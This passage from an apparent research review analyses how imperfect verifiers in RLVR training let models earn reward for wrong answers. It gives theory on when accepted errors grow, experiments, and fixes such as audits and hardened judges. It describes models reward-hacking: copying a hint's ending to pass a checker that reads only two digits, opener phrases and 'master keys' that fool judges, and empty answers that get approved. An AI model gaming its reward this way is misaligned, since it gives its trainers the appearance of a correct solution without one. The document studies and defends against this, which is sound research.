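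Rewards can also become less accurate over a whole training run. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) includes a run in which the share of correct rewards fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within 260 steps while the measured reward kept rising. In a study of medical answers graded against a list of criteria, a weak judge was wrong about 39% of the criteria it newly credited early in training and 65% later. Gupta and Joshi also cite a verifier without an answer key that accepted 32% of a weak model's wrong answers but 83% of a strong model's, presumably because a strong model's mistakes look more convincing. That comparison used different models, not stages of one training run. Gupta and Joshi consider a similar drift likely but unproven for verifiers that do have an answer key.

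Unplanned failures are realistic, but they are weaker evidence about causes than planted errors. Researchers seldom know the verifier's error rate when a run goes wrong, and they cannot repeat the run with only the error removed. They are also more likely to write about a spectacular collapse than about an imperfect judge that caused no trouble, so the published cases are a poor guide to how common collapse is. Li and colleagues avoid some of these problems by comparing two versions of one judge over ten runs each, but their main comparison covers a single pair of models. The field's reliance on Qwen models also makes it less certain that the findings generalize, as does the size of the trained models, which rarely exceeds 32 billion parameters.

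### When accepted errors gain on correct answers

Theory can replace some of the missing controls. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. (This kind of training is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR.) The analysis uses gradient flow, an idealised version of training that follows the exact gradient in infinitely small steps.

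Let p be the share of the model's answers that the verifier accepts, and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Gradient flow never lowers p, but q may rise or fall because every accepted answer gets the same reward, whether or not it is correct.

Which way q moves depends on how the model's parameters link three groups of answers: correct ones (G), accepted errors (H) and rejected ones (N). For each group, let s be the gradient of the logarithm of its total probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the group more likely. Moya and colleagues prove that q grows exactly when

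(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

The first term, called correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour accepted errors over correct answers. If it is negative, learning to be correct works against the accepted errors. The second term, hack bias, arises because accepted errors also earn reward, which pushes the model towards them. It is never negative, and it increases with q if the gradients stay the same.

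If a question has three possible answers, one from each group, and a softmax policy has a separate parameter for each, the leakage is −1 and the hack bias is 2q. Accepted errors therefore grow as a share of accepted answers only if they already make up more than half of them. The more common accepted answer displaces the other.

Now suppose a single parameter controls how strongly an answer shows a style that the judge tends to accept. Rejected answers show it at strength 0, correct ones at 1 and accepted errors at 2. The leakage is 1, so q grows however small its starting value. Openers like "Thought process:" may work this way. Training would make the phrase more likely because it appears in good solutions, and would raise the probability of answering with only the phrase even more. Exact tabular NPG would leave q unchanged in both examples, because it multiplies the probabilities of equally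 rewarded answers by the same factor.

A model can improve even as q rises, because the share of all its answers that are correct is p(1 − q). If p rises from 0.5 to 0.8 while q rises from 0.1 to 0.3, this share grows from 0.45 to 0.56. If q rises to 0.5 instead, the share falls to 0.40. In a simulated one-step problem, Moya and colleagues found that correctness improved when q started at 0.1, improved and then declined when q started at 0.3, and declined throughout when q started at 0.5.

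The condition applies only to a single point in training, because the gradients change as the model learns. It also leaves out false negatives, sampling noise and clipping. For a large model, a designer cannot evaluate the condition without knowing which accepted answers are wrong.

### Why the training record cannot reveal accepted errors

Moya and colleagues show that the data produced during training cannot alone guarantee that a designer will recognise accepted errors. Suppose two worlds have the same model, questions and verifier, but every accepted program is right in the first, while some accepted programs in the second fail on inputs that the tests omit. If training starts with the same random choices in both, the model draws the same question, writes the same program and receives the same reward, so the update is also the same. This repeats at every step until training ends, so both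 worlds produce identical data.

The two records are identical, including all rewards, probabilities and gradients. An alarm computed from the record must therefore go off equally often in both worlds, so its detection rate equals its false-alarm rate. Neither a longer record nor more queries to the same verifier helps. The argument resembles the paired worlds of the no-free-lunch theorem, but here the verifier's rejections are known to be correct, and only the correctness of the answers it accepts is uncertain.

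Knowing that some accepted answers are wrong is not enough either. The record is equally consistent with different sets of them being wrong, and an update that suppresses errors if one set is wrong suppresses correct answers if a different set is wrong. A KL penalty uses only the policy and the verifier, so it cannot guarantee fewer errors without losing correct answers. It can still help in practice if the starting policy is good.

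These guarantees must hold whatever the task, but people usually know more about their task than the guarantees assume. Anyone who reads "Thought process:" can see that it isn't a solution, and Zhao and colleagues could see that something was wrong when the answers became so short. Such knowledge rules out most of the alternative worlds. It helps much less with a plausible program that fails on one unusual input, because a reader would have to do the missing check.

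### Correcting the update with audits

The missing information can come from audits, in which a person or a better program determines whether an accepted answer is correct. Moya and colleagues use the audited errors to estimate the gradient of the probability of accepted errors. They remove the part of this gradient that would change how fast overall acceptance grows, then subtract a multiple λ of the remainder from each update. Because accepted answers are either correct or errors, any probability that this correction removes from errors goes to correct answers.

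In the example with three separate parameters, suppose the model gives the correct answer with probability 0.3, the accepted error with probability 0.3 and the rejected answer with probability 0.4. Ordinary training raises the first two probabilities at a rate of 0.043 each. The correction lowers the error's parameter by 0.15λ, raises the correct answer's by the same amount and does not change the rejected answer's. With λ = 2, the probability of the error falls at a rate of 0.047 while that of the correct answer rises at 0.133. Their combined probability grows at 0.086, the same rate as without the correction. If λ is below 0.96, the error still becomes more common, though more slowly than the correct answer.

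Moya and colleagues tested the method on Qwen2-0.5B with an artificial task. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two. Each prompt also contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned full reward. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of answers to test questions, but only 2.2% were correct. With the correction, 97.2% were correct when every accepted answer was audited and 95.2% when a random quarter were.

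The run with a quarter of the audits is more useful than the run with all of them, because a designer with complete audits could train on the audit results directly. Even a quarter is expensive if each audit needs an expert, but auditing fewer answers makes the correction noisier. If the designer audits one accepted answer in a hundred, each error found must be given a hundred times the weight to keep the estimate right on average, and a single batch may contain none. The audits also have to continue as the model changes, because a correction based on early errors may be in the wrong direction later. The task had one simple loophole, available on every prompt, which probably made it easy for a few audits to represent the rest.

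### Repairing the verifier

Li and colleagues instead changed what the verifier accepts. They fine-tuned the Qwen3-30B judge on 10,000 examples, half of which it should accept and half reject. The examples to reject included strings it had wrongly accepted. In training on MATH, this lowered the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, and the median from 168 to 40. None of the 20 runs on MATH and GSM8K collapsed, compared with 8 of 20 using the original judge. The fine-tuned judge also approved only 74 empty answers over the 20 runs, compared with 11,594 for the original judge, although the model being trained had found that trick by itself.

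A new search produced 3,954 more strings, and the hardened judge still wrongly accepted at least one of them for about 10% of problems. In two of the ten MATH runs, the average answer still shrank to fewer than 30 words, even though the judge accepted few wrong ones. Zhao and colleagues hardened a smaller judge by adding 20,000 opening sentences, labelled as wrong, to its training data. That judge then accepted master keys only 0.1% of the time and kept its accuracy on ordinary answers, but they did not report training a model against it.

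Rechecking only the rejected answers is enough to deal with false rejections. *TinyV* uses a small model to recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejects. Gupta and Joshi report that this added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step take 6% longer. However, a much more accurate verifier does not always lead to a much better model. The verifier xVerify clearly outperformed a standard maths checker at classifying answers but improved the trained model by only 0.8 points.

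In programming tasks, C. Zhang found that 16 sample solutions per task were enough to predict which test suites would reward wrong code. Repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the false positives. Since those false positives had hardly affected what the model learned, the main benefit may be a more accurate training score. The new tests also need checking, because an audit of tests that language models wrote to close loopholes found that 61.9% were defective and rejected the known correct solution.

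To block the label-listing shortcut, Helff and co-authors used a checker that tests the response on an equivalent version of the puzzle. This kept the measured and true rewards close throughout training. The checker works because its designers already knew about the shortcut.

Occasional trusted checks require less foresight. With a planted trigger, training collapsed unless the correct verifier was used at every second update, but models that supply their own answer keys seem to need less help. *JURY-RL* (2026) rewards the majority answer only if a machine-checked proof confirms it. One model trained this way averaged 35.40 on nine benchmarks, compared with 35.56 when trained on true answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when those problems were chosen by a targeted method, but not when they were chosen at random.
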